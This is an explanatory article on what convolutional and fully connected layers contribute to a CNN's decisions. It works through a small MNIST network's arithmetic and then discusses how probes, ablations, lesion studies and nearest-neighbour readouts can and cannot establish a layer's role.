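# What Convolutional and Fully Connected Layers Contribute to a CNN's Decisions

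## How convolutional and fully connected layers work

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. CNNs are most often used to classify images, taking pixels as input and producing a score for each possible class. The network is a series of layers made up of units. Each unit computes a single number from the previous layer, and the weights determine how much each input counts. Convolutional and fully connected layers perform most of the computation. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own weight for every unit in the previous layer.

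Research papers usually describe convolutional layers as detecting features such as edges and corners, and fully connected layers as combining those features into a decision. This is a claim about what trained networks do, but the two layer types are defined only by how their units are connected. Judging the claim requires knowing how far those connections determine what a layer does.

A small network that reads handwritten digits can show every step. Its images come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network has two convolutional layers, the first with 20 filters and the second with 50, all 5 × 5. A pooling step follows each convolutional layer, and two fully connected layers of 500 and 10 units come last. Trencseni (2019), in *Solving MNIST with Pytorch and SKL*, explains this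 same network, which then came as an example with PyTorch, a library for building neural networks.

### From pixels to class scores

An MNIST picture enters the network as a grid of 28 × 28 brightness values. A filter in the first convolutional layer is a grid of 5 × 5 weights. Lay it over the top left corner of the picture, multiply each of the 25 weights by the pixel beneath it, sum the products and add one more adjustable number, the bias. The result is the output of one unit. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and repeat with the same weights, and so on across and down the picture. The grid of results is a feature map. In general, if the input consists of $M$ grids $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and each filter is $k$ wide and $k$ high, filter $c$ gives at row $i$ and column $j$ the value

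$$a_c(i,j) = b_c + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{p=0}^{k-1}\sum_{q=0}^{k-1} w_{c,m}(p,q)\; x_m(i+p,\, j+q)$$

where the $w$ are the weights and $b_c$ is the bias. The weights carry no index for $i$ or $j$: they are the same everywhere, which is what "weight sharing" means.

A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives a large value wherever a bright area borders a dark area to its right, so its feature map shows where one kind of vertical edge appears. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into a picture 28 pixels wide at 28 − 5 + 1 = 24 positions. The first layer has 20 filters, so it produces 20 maps of 24 × 24. Each filter has 25 weights and one bias, which gives the layer 20 × (25 + 1) = 520 parameters.

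The reasoning behind this design goes back to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), which described the digit reader LeNet-5. The paper argued that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, so its weights can be the same everywhere. Shifting the image then shifts the feature map by the same amount. A fully connected layer could in principle learn something similar, but training would have to produce near-copies of the same detector at many locations, which takes a very large number of examples.

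The network then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0, a)$, which replaces every negative value with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, two successive layers of weighted sums would be equivalent to one, so adding layers would gain nothing.

Pooling then shrinks the maps. The example uses max pooling, which cuts each map into blocks of 2 × 2 and keeps the largest value in each:

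$$y_c(i,j) = \max_{p,q \in \{0,1\}} x_c(2i+p,\, 2j+q)$$

Max pooling reduces the maps from 24 × 24 to 12 × 12 and adds no parameters. LeNet-5 averaged values instead of taking the maximum, but for the same purpose. LeCun and colleagues held that once a layer has detected a feature, only its rough position relative to other features matters. They gave the example of a seven, which has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right, and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The exact positions of these features vary from one writer to the next, so keeping them can hurt recognition.

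The second convolutional layer works like the first, except that its input has 20 grids instead of one. Each of its 50 filters has 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 weights and a bias, which makes 25,050 parameters in all. A filter can give a high value when a particular edge lies just above a particular corner, so a convolutional layer after the first already combines nearby features based on their relative positions. The second layer's maps measure 12 − 5 + 1 = 8 on a side, and a second pooling step reduces them to 4.

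What remains is a stack of 50 maps of 4 × 4. Flattening writes these 4 × 4 × 50 = 800 values out in one long row, always in the same order. Each fully connected unit $u$ then computes

$$z_u = b_u + \sum_{v=1}^{N} w_{u,v}\, x_v$$

with $N = 800$ for the first fully connected layer. Its 500 units need 500 × (800 + 1) = 400,500 parameters. After another ReLU, the last layer computes ten scores from the 500 values, one per digit, with 10 × (500 + 1) = 5,010 parameters.

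Ten units connected directly to the 800 values would be enough to give ten scores, but the extra layer lets the network form non-linear combinations of the features. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) gives this reason for LeNet-5, where another fully connected layer brings the output to the right size.

Softmax, finally, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

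$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

For three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax doesn't change the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score is the network's answer with or without it.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels and adjusts the weights in every layer, a little at a time, to reduce one overall measure of error. This procedure does not assign detection to one layer and decision-making to another. The designer fixes how much of the previous layer each unit connects to and which weights must be equal, and any division of labour within those limits results from training.

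### What the numbers add up to

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. In the first convolutional layer, this region is 5 × 5 pixels. Each unit in the first pooling layer combines a 2 × 2 block of convolutional units whose fields are one pixel apart, so its own field is 6 × 6. The fields of adjacent pooled units are two pixels apart. A unit in the second convolutional layer covers a 5 × 5 block of pooled units, so its field is 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 pixels wide. The second pooling layer widens the field by another two pixels, to 16 × 16.

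| Layer | Output | Receptive field | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 24 × 24 × 20 | 5 × 5 | 520 | 288,000 |
| Pooling 1 | 12 × 12 × 20 | 6 × 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution 2 | 8 × 8 × 50 | 14 × 14 | 25,050 | 1,600,000 |
| Pooling 2 | 4 × 4 × 50 | 16 × 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected 1 | 500 | 28 × 28 | 400,500 | 400,000 |
| Fully connected 2 | 10 | 28 × 28 | 5,010 | 5,000 |
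| Total | | | 431,080 | 2,293,000 |

(Trencseni's own total is 431,120, because he counts 50 biases in the last layer where there are only 10.)

The 16 × 16 fields start at every fourth pixel, and four in a row span the image exactly. Each covers about a third of the image area, but the digits are smaller than the image. According to LeCun and colleagues, each digit fits in a box of at most 20 × 20 pixels, centred in the 28 × 28 image. A unit near the middle of the last pooled map can therefore depend on up to 64% of that box. No unit before the fully connected layers can depend on all of a full-sized digit, though some come fairly close.

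The two fully connected layers hold about 94% of the parameters, but the convolutional layers perform about 82% of the multiplications. Weight sharing explains the difference. For each image, the network uses each weight in the first convolutional layer 576 times and each weight in the second 64 times, but each fully connected weight only once.

The 94% figure does not hold for every small digit network. *Writing a PyTorch module*, from Fleuret's course notes, describes a similar network in which stronger pooling leaves only 256 values to flatten. Its first fully connected layer has 51,400 parameters, about as many as the 51,264 in its second convolutional layer.

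The exact layout matters somewhat because Lee (2019), in *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks*, drew conclusions about the roles of layers from a network of very nearly this shape. Lee describes it as a variation of LeNet-5 with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, taken from PyTorch's official example, but does not give the numbers of filters. That example has existed in several versions. One copied in a PyTorch forum thread, *How to calculate the first parameter of nn.Linear()*, has 10 and 20 filters and a fully connected layer of only 50 units. CERN's *Classifier for the MNIST dataset using PyTorch*, adapted from PyTorch's documentation, has 32 and 64 filters of 3 × 3. Trencseni's copy dates from May 2019, a few months before Lee's paper, but Lee cites a 2018 release. The network with 20 and 50 filters is therefore only a plausible candidate, and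 it serves here as an illustration.

The name "LeNet-5" is used for different networks. *FreezeNet* (2020) uses "LeNet-5-Caffe" for a layout that, like the example, flattens 50 maps of 4 × 4 into 800 values. A survey, *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), lists a network under the name "LeNet-5" with 431,000 weights and 2.3 million multiplications, which match the totals in the table. The original 1998 network had 60,000 trainable parameters.

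### One operation under two sets of constraints

The formulas for the two layer types look different mainly because the convolution formula indexes rows and columns. In the example's first fully connected layer, each unit's 800 weights can be arranged as a 4 × 4 filter with one grid of weights for each of the 50 input maps. Those maps are also 4 × 4, so the filter fits at exactly one position, where the convolution formula gives the same 800 products and the same sum as the fully connected formula. The 500 units become 500 filters, each producing a map with a single value, and the last layer becomes ten 1 × 1 filters.

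Long and colleagues used this in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) to convert image classifiers into networks that label regions of an image. *Fully Convolutional Neural Networks for Dynamic Object Detection in Grid Maps* (2017) notes that the conversion requires no new training because copying the weights is enough. The converted digit network also accepts larger pictures. A 32 × 32 pixel picture gives maps of 28, 14, 10 and 5 on a side. The 4 × 4 filters then fit at 2 × 2 positions, so the output is a 2 × 2 grid of class scores, with one set for each 28 × 28 window.

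A convolutional layer can also be written as a fully connected layer. The first convolutional layer takes 784 values and produces 24 × 24 × 20 = 11,520. A fully connected layer between the same numbers of units would have about 9 million weights. The convolutional layer is equivalent to that layer with all but 288,000 of the weights set to zero and the rest sharing 500 distinct values.

Convolutional and fully connected layers differ in reach (a small patch or the whole map) and in weight sharing (the same weights at every position or separate ones). A designer can vary these separately. For instance, a layer could use small patches but separate weights at each position. The example's first layer would have 288,000 weights if built this way, and it would fit neither definition.

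A fully connected layer's structure does not encode which inputs are neighbours, so, as LeCun and colleagues note, reordering the inputs in the same way for every example would not change the outcome of training. The layer does have a separate weight for each feature at each location, so it can treat a corner at the upper left differently from the same corner at the lower right. Long and colleagues describe such layers as discarding spatial coordinates. This is true of the output, since the 500 values form no map, but a feature's location can still affect those values.

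The fifth layer of LeNet-5 can be classed as either convolutional or fully connected. It applies 120 filters of 5 × 5 to maps that are also 5 × 5, so each of its units connects to every unit in the previous layer. LeCun and colleagues labelled it convolutional because a larger input image would make its maps larger than a single value. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* lists the same layer, with the same 48,120 parameters, as fully connected. The layer holds four fifths of the network's parameters, so convolutional layers account for about 83% of the total if it is counted as convolutional and about 3% if it is not.

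### The standard account

The usual description of the two roles predates deep CNNs. LeCun and colleagues started from the standard recognition system of the time, which had two modules. A feature extractor, mostly designed by hand, turned the image into a short list of informative values, and a general-purpose trainable classifier, often a fully connected network, sorted those lists into classes. The convolutional network was new because it could, in their words, "be seen as synthesizing" its own feature extractor.

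Later authors mapped the two modules onto the two layer types. *High-Resolution Semantic Labeling with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes convolution and pooling layers that extract spatial features and a few fully connected layers that compute the classification from them. *DeepObfuscation* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2018), a paper on protecting networks from piracy, states that the convolutional layers serve as a feature extractor and the fully connected layers as a classifier. This mapping fits the 1998 paper less neatly, because there the first layers extract elementary features and "subsequent layers", several of them convolutional, combine them to detect higher-order features.

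Recent papers still use parts of this account. Vashishtha, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), reviewing CNNs for detecting machine faults in *Advancing machine fault diagnosis*, credit the networks with a special ability to extract spatial features. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025), which tests a new interpretability method on LeNet and MNIST, appeals to a hierarchy that runs from basic shapes in early layers to abstract features in later ones. This hierarchy sorts layers by depth, which is hard to distinguish from sorting them by type in LeNet because its fully connected layers are also its last ones.

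The account is useful in transfer learning, where engineers reuse a trained network for a new task. Xu and colleagues took a ResNet trained on one set of small photographs and adapted it to another set with only 500 labelled images per class. Training from scratch gave 58.67% accuracy. Keeping the convolutional layers fixed and retraining only the fully connected layer gave 72.91%, so the old features helped the new classifier. Adjusting all the layers gave 77.94%, so the features depended on the original task more than a clean division into two modules would suggest.

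Much of the evidence on layer roles comes from a few larger networks, most of them built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Impact of Fully Connected Layers on Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Basha, Dubey and colleagues, 2019) gives the layer counts. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. VGG-16, from 2014, extends that design to 16 layers with weights, the last three of them fully connected. ResNet, from 2015, adds the input of each small group of layers back to the group's output, which made networks of 152 layers trainable. Its only fully connected layer computes the class scores.

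In the two older designs, the fully connected layers hold most of the parameters, with 58 of 60 million in AlexNet and 123 of 138 million in VGG-16. According to Basha and colleagues, a network with few convolutional layers needs fully connected layers because the receptive fields at the end of its convolutional part do not cover the whole image, so later layers have to combine the parts. The digit network, with its 16 × 16 receptive fields, is an example. This explanation applies less to a very deep network, where the last convolutional units can already depend on the entire image, and ResNet works without any hidden fully connected layers.

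### Confusion matrices

Accuracy is a single number and hides which classes a network mixes up. A confusion matrix shows this: it has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of test images with that combination. Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Trencseni trained the example network to 99.12% accuracy and printed its full ten-by-ten matrix. The part of it for the digits 4, 7 and 9 reads:

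| True digit | Predicted 4 | Predicted 7 | Predicted 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 975 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 1,019 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 987 |

The matrix need not be symmetric. The network misclassified seven 9s as 4s but only three 4s as 9s. Of its 88 mistakes across all ten digits, 22 were misclassified 9s, more than for any other digit, while only five were other digits misclassified as 9s. These counts come from one training run, and with so few errors, another run could easily look different.

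A confusion matrix needs a predicted class for every image, and in an ordinary CNN only the last layer provides one. The second pooling layer outputs 800 values, so a confusion matrix for that layer requires an additional classifier that predicts a digit from them.

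## What it means to give a layer a role

Suppose a classifier trained on the second pooling layer's 800 values names the right digit for nearly every test image. It is tempting to conclude that the role of that layer, or of the convolutional layers before it, is to identify digits. The result supports much less than that. "This layer does X" can make at least five different claims:

- Readability: a classifier can read X from the layer's activity.
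- Use: later layers use X when they compute the output.
- Reliance: the trained network fails at X without the layer.
- Indispensability: a network trained without the layer cannot learn X.
- Shaping: training shaped the layer for X.

### The evidence each claim needs

To establish readability, an experimenter trains an auxiliary classifier, or readout, on some images and tests it on others. The score means little by itself. The rest of the digit network already gets nearly every digit right from those 800 values, so a powerful enough readout could find the digit in any layer or in the raw pixels. A linear probe, which is a single linear classifier, tests only whether weighted sums of the activity are enough to tell the classes apart. Comparing its score with the same probe's score on the layer's input shows how much the layer added.

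The claim that a network uses a layer's information about X is a causal claim. In the terms of *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods for interpreting neural networks, the layer's activity is a mediator, an intermediate step between an input cause and an output effect. To test the claim, an experimenter changes the part of the activity that reflects X, leaves the rest alone, runs the later layers on the result and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, warn that this kind of analysis breaks down in brains, because experimenters record only a tiny proportion of the neurons and the others can confound the result. Experimenters can avoid that problem in a CNN by recording every unit, but it is still hard to change X and nothing else.

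Testing whether a network relies on a layer requires ablation, and the result depends on what replaces the layer's outputs. If all outputs of any one layer in the digit network are set to zero, the later layers compute the same ten scores for every image, and accuracy drops to about one in ten. Since this happens whichever layer is zeroed, the test can't distinguish one layer's role from another's. Ablation becomes informative when the experimenter removes only part of a layer or replaces its outputs with plausible values, and also checks which other abilities the network keeps.

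Testing whether a layer is indispensable requires training new networks from scratch without it, preferably several times and with a similar number of parameters. The layer is not indispensable if even one of these networks succeeds, but failures are evidence only against the designs and training methods tried. Testing whether training shaped a layer requires comparing the trained layer with the same layer before training, or after training on a different task. Freezing the layer at its initial weights and training the rest of the network shows whether the shaping mattered for accuracy.

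In real CNNs, a probe can often read a class from units that the network relies on little to recognize that class. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied AlexNet, VGG-16 and two newer networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they sorted every layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups by how selectively the units responded to that class and how active they were on average. They fitted a linear probe to each group, then set the group's outputs to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Probes did best on highly selective groups, including units that responded more to other classes than to the target. But setting selective units to zero often lowered the correct class's rank only slightly. The largest drops came from groups that were both highly selective and highly active, which made up only a small part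 of the units on which probes did well.

### Three hard cases

The five claims are easiest to tell apart in cases where some hold and others fail. Here are three such cases, where X is telling digits apart. In the first, a layer has random weights that stay fixed while the later layers train. In the second, removing either of two layers does not hurt performance, but removing both does. In the third, a layer only multiplies its input by a constant, but removing it ruins the output.

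| Claim | Random layer | One of the redundant pair | Rescaling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no better than from its input |
| Use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indispensability | Usually no | No | No |
| Shaping | No | Possibly | No |

A layer with random weights that were never trained can still preserve the information in its input. Suppose the layer computes $y = Wx$ from pixels $x$, with at least as many outputs as inputs. For any linear classifier with weights $v$ on the pixels, there are almost always weights $u$ that give the same result on the outputs, because $u^\top W = v^\top$ has a solution whenever the columns of $W$ are independent, and random columns almost always are. A linear probe can therefore identify the digit about as well from the layer's outputs as from the pixels. Ablation also gives a positive result, because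 the later layers were trained on $y$ and fail when the layer is removed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents the same problem in practice. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans from a dead salmon found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. In the paper's own example, a simple probe of BERT, a language model, could predict better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, even though the model's weights were random. The paper proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and crediting the trained network only with the difference. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false findings and shrank others substantially. The comparison is easy to run, and without it a readability result is very little evidence of what training achieved.

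Suppose two redundant layers, A and B, sit side by side. Each outputs 1 when a certain stroke is present and 0 otherwise, and the next layer keeps the larger value. Setting A to 0 changes nothing as long as B still works, but setting A to 1 when the stroke is absent produces a false alarm, which shows that the next layer does use A. Steps in a chain can also be redundant. If one ReLU directly follows another, deleting either has no effect, but deleting both lets negative values through. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination and treats it as the main weakness of causal methods, since several incompatible explanations can each pass the test.

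Removing parts in combination helps show what each contributes. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) removed each node and link of a small network that played an arcade game, and compared these single removals with removing several elements at once. One way to summarise such results is the Shapley value, a part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could join. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates it with an orchestra, where the other string players can usually cover for a missing violinist, but losing the conductor can disrupt everyone's playing.

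For the redundant pair, whichever layer is added first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The rescaling layer and the layer after it also get ½ each if the output needs both, because performance rises from 0 to 1 only when the second of them is added. Shapley values therefore don't distinguish redundant layers from layers that are both needed. Removing one layer at a time does, because performance stays at 1 in the first case and falls to 0 in the second.

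The rescaling layer might multiply values between 0 and 1 by 100 for units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 50)$. Without it, those units would always output zero. But the next layer could have learned weights 100 times larger instead, and a probe can identify digits equally well from the rescaling layer's input or output. The layer passes on information about the digits without making them easier to tell apart, so a claim about a layer's role needs a comparison of its input and output.

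### Lesioning a microprocessor

Neuroscientists routinely infer the roles of brain parts from lesions and correlations, mostly without any way to check their answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied these methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's 3,510-transistor processor, which engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

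For the lesions, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and recorded whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped exactly one for 186. These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip. The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, but a researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording doubted that the pattern would carry over to other games.

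Correlations did no better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five shown in the paper have no direct part in setting brightness. Jonas and Kording suspected that the link came from differences between stages of the game. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether adding one signal's past improves the prediction of another signal over using that signal's own past alone. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

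The lesion data were good evidence of reliance, but it was a mistake to read them as evidence of purpose, which is the counterpart of shaping in a designed chip. The brightness correlations showed that brightness was readable, but not that the chip used it. Hayne and colleagues' results on CNNs could be misread in the same way. In AlexNet, the unit group whose loss most hurt recognition of bookcases was in the third convolutional layer, and losing it lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of bird, the most damaging group was in the second fully connected layer. These results don't justify calling the third convolutional layer the bookcase layer, and Hayne and colleagues caution that their groups differ in size between layers, which makes the layers hard to compare.

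Lesion studies can also identify the right part. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with no picture all have damage to the video card. The inference that the card is responsible for the picture is correct because the card has only one function, but it doesn't explain how the card works. A CNN layer is a large component like the card, but every image in the digit network passes through every layer, so in that respect layers resemble the shared adders.

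### Replies and a better standard

Jonas and Kording qualified their conclusion. They had simulated only the first seconds of each game, and they thought lesions would be more informative if the chip were repeating a single operation. In a blog post quoted by Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016) and by noigroup, the cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming judged most of the analyses misleading or trivial and found the results humbling for his field.

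In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster objected that brains differ from chips, where he expected a part's activity to be a better guide to whether the part is needed. In a study of larval zebrafish, destroying small groups of neurons whose activity tracked swimming had very mixed effects, and in one case the fish swam more often. Benster gave no comparable measurements for chips. He also suggested a method that is more useful for CNNs, which involves setting the inputs of a small part directly, observing its output, and working up from transistors to logic gates to adders. This is easy for a CNN unit but difficult at the next level up, because nobody knows in advance what the modules are.

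Others defended assigning functions but asked for more rigour. Barack and Jaegle (2019), replying to a different critic in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, argued that no longer assigning functions to parts of the brain would undermine explanation in cognitive neuroscience altogether. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) concluded that the field needs a formal definition of understanding a circuit, and proposed one based on interventions.

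Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thought that artificial networks would be a better testing ground for neuroscience methods than a processor, since they share more basic properties with brains. We also don't know how they work overall, so a method can't succeed just by confirming what its users already believed. Lindsay proposed grading a method's result on four levels: uninterpretable, suggestive, specific enough to guide a new experiment, and confirmed by that experiment. For example, an analysis of a network that reads noisy digits might separate activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the separation is real, deleting the noise-related activity should improve accuracy. Lindsay and David Bau later argued for such tests again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (abstract, Northeastern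 University).

By this standard, most statements about what a layer does reach only the second or third level. To reach a higher level, a statement must make a prediction that could fail, which for CNNs requires defining exactly what "detect", "combine" and "decide" mean. Jonas and Kording made a similar point about the chip, noting that they could have searched for adders if they had known it contained them.

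### Detection, combination and decision

A unit detects a pattern if its output is high when the pattern is present in its receptive field and low when it is absent. A test for this should use pairs of images that differ only in the pattern. Otherwise, the unit may be responding to something that tends to accompany the pattern, as the "brightness" transistors were.

A unit combines patterns A and B if its response to one depends on the other. With $r$ for the response to an image that contains both, one or neither, the measure is

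$$I = r(A,B) - r(A) - r(B) + r(\varnothing)$$

If $I$ is zero, the two effects add. Moving A relative to B while keeping both in the image shows whether their relative position matters.

Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + k - 1.5)$, where $s = 1$ if a horizontal stroke is present, $k = 1$ if there is a corner at its end, and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so $I = 0.5$ and the unit combines the two. It also detects a larger pattern, a stroke that ends in a corner, like the top of a seven. An edge detector in the first layer likewise detects an edge by combining pixels. Lindsay describes a weighted sum followed by a non-linear step as the basic function of artificial neurons in general, so detecting and combining are not separate operations that belong to different layer types. Layers can differ in which patterns they respond to, how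 large those patterns are and how much their positions matter.

The digit network's last layer has no ReLU after its weighted sums, so $I$ is zero for any two of its 500 inputs. The layer adds up evidence from its input features but does not combine them in the strict sense, though combining features into a decision is its supposed role.

The last layer always decides in the trivial sense that it comes last. A testable definition is that the decision is in place at a layer if a linear readout of the layer's activity gives the network's own answer, including its mistakes. By this definition, the digit network's decision is in place one layer before the end, because the last layer is itself a linear readout of that layer's 500 values. Finding out whether it is in place any earlier takes an experiment. The images that the network gets right are little help, because a readout that always named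 the true digit would match the network on all of them. The evidence therefore has to come from the network's 88 mistakes.

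## Reading a layer with an auxiliary classifier

To get a predicted digit from the digit network's second pooling layer, an experimenter first freezes the network's weights. The experimenter then runs the 60,000 training images through the network and stores the 800 values that the layer outputs for each image, together with the image's label. These activity patterns and labels are the training data for the readout. The 10,000 test images then go through the frozen network in the same way, and the readout predicts a digit from each activity pattern. Repeating this with a new readout for each layer gives one accuracy figure and one confusion matrix per layer.

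Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a very simple readout, the linear probe. From a layer's activity pattern $h$, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

which is the same calculation as in the network's own last layer. For the second pooling layer, $W$ and $b$ have 10 × (800 + 1) = 8,010 entries. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. The training problem for a linear probe is convex, which means that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A poor score is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky training run.

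### The true label or the network's answer

An experimenter can score an auxiliary classifier against the true labels or against the network's own predictions. Scoring against the true labels measures how easily a classifier can read the class from the layer. Scoring against the network's predictions measures how much of the network's decision is already present in that layer.

The digit network makes only 88 mistakes in 10,000, so the two scores never differ by more than 0.88 percentage points. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to count how often the readout gives the true digit, the network's wrong digit or some third digit on those 88 images. These counts are imprecise because there are so few images. If the readout repeats the network's mistake on half of the images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

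The same choice between the network's answers and the true labels comes up when training the readout, but it usually matters less there. If the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the two sets of labels are nearly identical, so the readout learns much the same thing from either.

### How accuracy changes with depth

Alain and Bengio began with a network much like the digit network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They placed probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. After training, the probes' test error fell at every step except for a small irregularity at the first fully connected layer, before its ReLU. Before training, when the weights were random, the error still fell from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. So on MNIST, probe error can fall a lot from layer to layer even in an untrained network.

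Training can make a larger difference on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, the probe's error was 99% on the input, 94% after the first of 16 blocks of convolutional layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, between the seventh and eighth blocks. Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability almost always increases with depth. This surprised them because training penalises errors only at the output and does not directly require earlier layers to separate the classes.

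To keep these probes small, they reduced each feature map to a single number. The probes therefore had 256 inputs in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones, which favours the later blocks. This difference can't explain most of the trend, since the error fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks that all had 1,024 maps. But the reduction also discards where each feature occurred, which may have hurt the early layers more, because an edge is of little use for identifying an object unless its location is known.

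For Inception v3, another ImageNet network, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen values from its layer. The probes' error again fell gradually with depth. The layers had between about 4,000 and 426,320 values, so the share a probe received ranged from about a quarter of its layer to about 0.2%. Alain and Bengio acknowledged that there was no simple way to make the comparison between layers fair.

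### Readouts of AlexNet-type networks

None of this compares convolutional with fully connected layers in a large network, since ResNet-50 has no hidden fully connected layers. AlexNet has two, so it is more useful here. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) gives readout scores for a version of AlexNet on PASCAL, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested a slightly modified AlexNet on two other collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. Their main readout was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which puts the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so these scores measure how useful their features are for new sets of classes. Neither network outputs predictions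 for the new classes, so there are none to compare with the readout's.

| Layer | PASCAL (mean average precision) | Caltech-101 (accuracy, %) | Caltech-256 (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 24.4 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| Convolutional 2 | 45.0 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| Convolutional 3 | 50.7 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| Convolutional 4 | 54.3 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| Convolutional 5 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| Fully connected 6 | 71.3 | – | – |
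| Fully connected 7 | 73.4 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

Mean average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above images that don't, averaged over the classes. The results in the PASCAL column come from late in the network's training on ImageNet.

In all three columns, going from layer 4 to layer 5 adds more than the two fully connected layers together, though for PASCAL the layer 5 score includes a pooling step that layer 4 lacks. The fully connected layers add 8.5 points on PASCAL and 6.1 on Caltech-256, but nothing on Caltech-101 with an SVM. With a softmax readout, which is also linear, layer 5 scores 82.9% on Caltech-101 and layer 7 scores 85.4%. The near-tie between these layers on Caltech-101 therefore depends partly on the readout, while the gap on Caltech-256 appears with both readouts.

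The later layers also needed training before they became easier to read than the earlier ones. After 5,000 training steps, about one pass through ImageNet, layer 7 scored 30.9 on PASCAL, below every other layer except the first.

### Nearest-neighbour readouts

A nearest-neighbour readout classifies without learning any weights. It stores the activity patterns of the training images, finds the $k$ stored patterns closest to a new one and takes a vote among their labels. Lee's library network also compares new patterns with stored ones, but stores only patterns that are dissimilar to each other.

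Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, combined such votes from all layers of a network. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which ignores how strong the activity is overall and compares only its distribution over the units. For an image $x$ and a candidate class $j$, they counted the neighbours that speak against $j$:

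$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\text{layers } l} \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } l \text{ with a label other than } j\}$$

They then compared this count with the counts for several hundred labelled images they had set aside. For instance, with 75 neighbours in each of four layers, an image has 300 neighbours. If 60 of them are not 9s, the count against 9 is 60. If 30 of 750 set-aside images have a count of at least 60 against their true class, the support for 9 is 30/750, or 4%. The method picks the class with the most support. Its accuracy was close to the network's: 99.1% versus 99.2% on MNIST, 90.9% versus 90.6% on photographed house numbers, and 93.6% versus 93.4% on traffic signs.

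Papernot and McDaniel argued that whenever a network makes a mistake, one of its layers must have moved the image towards the wrong class, because the input is by definition in the right one. This doesn't follow. A 9 written like a 4 belongs with the 9s because of its label, but its nearest neighbours in raw pixel space may already be 4s.

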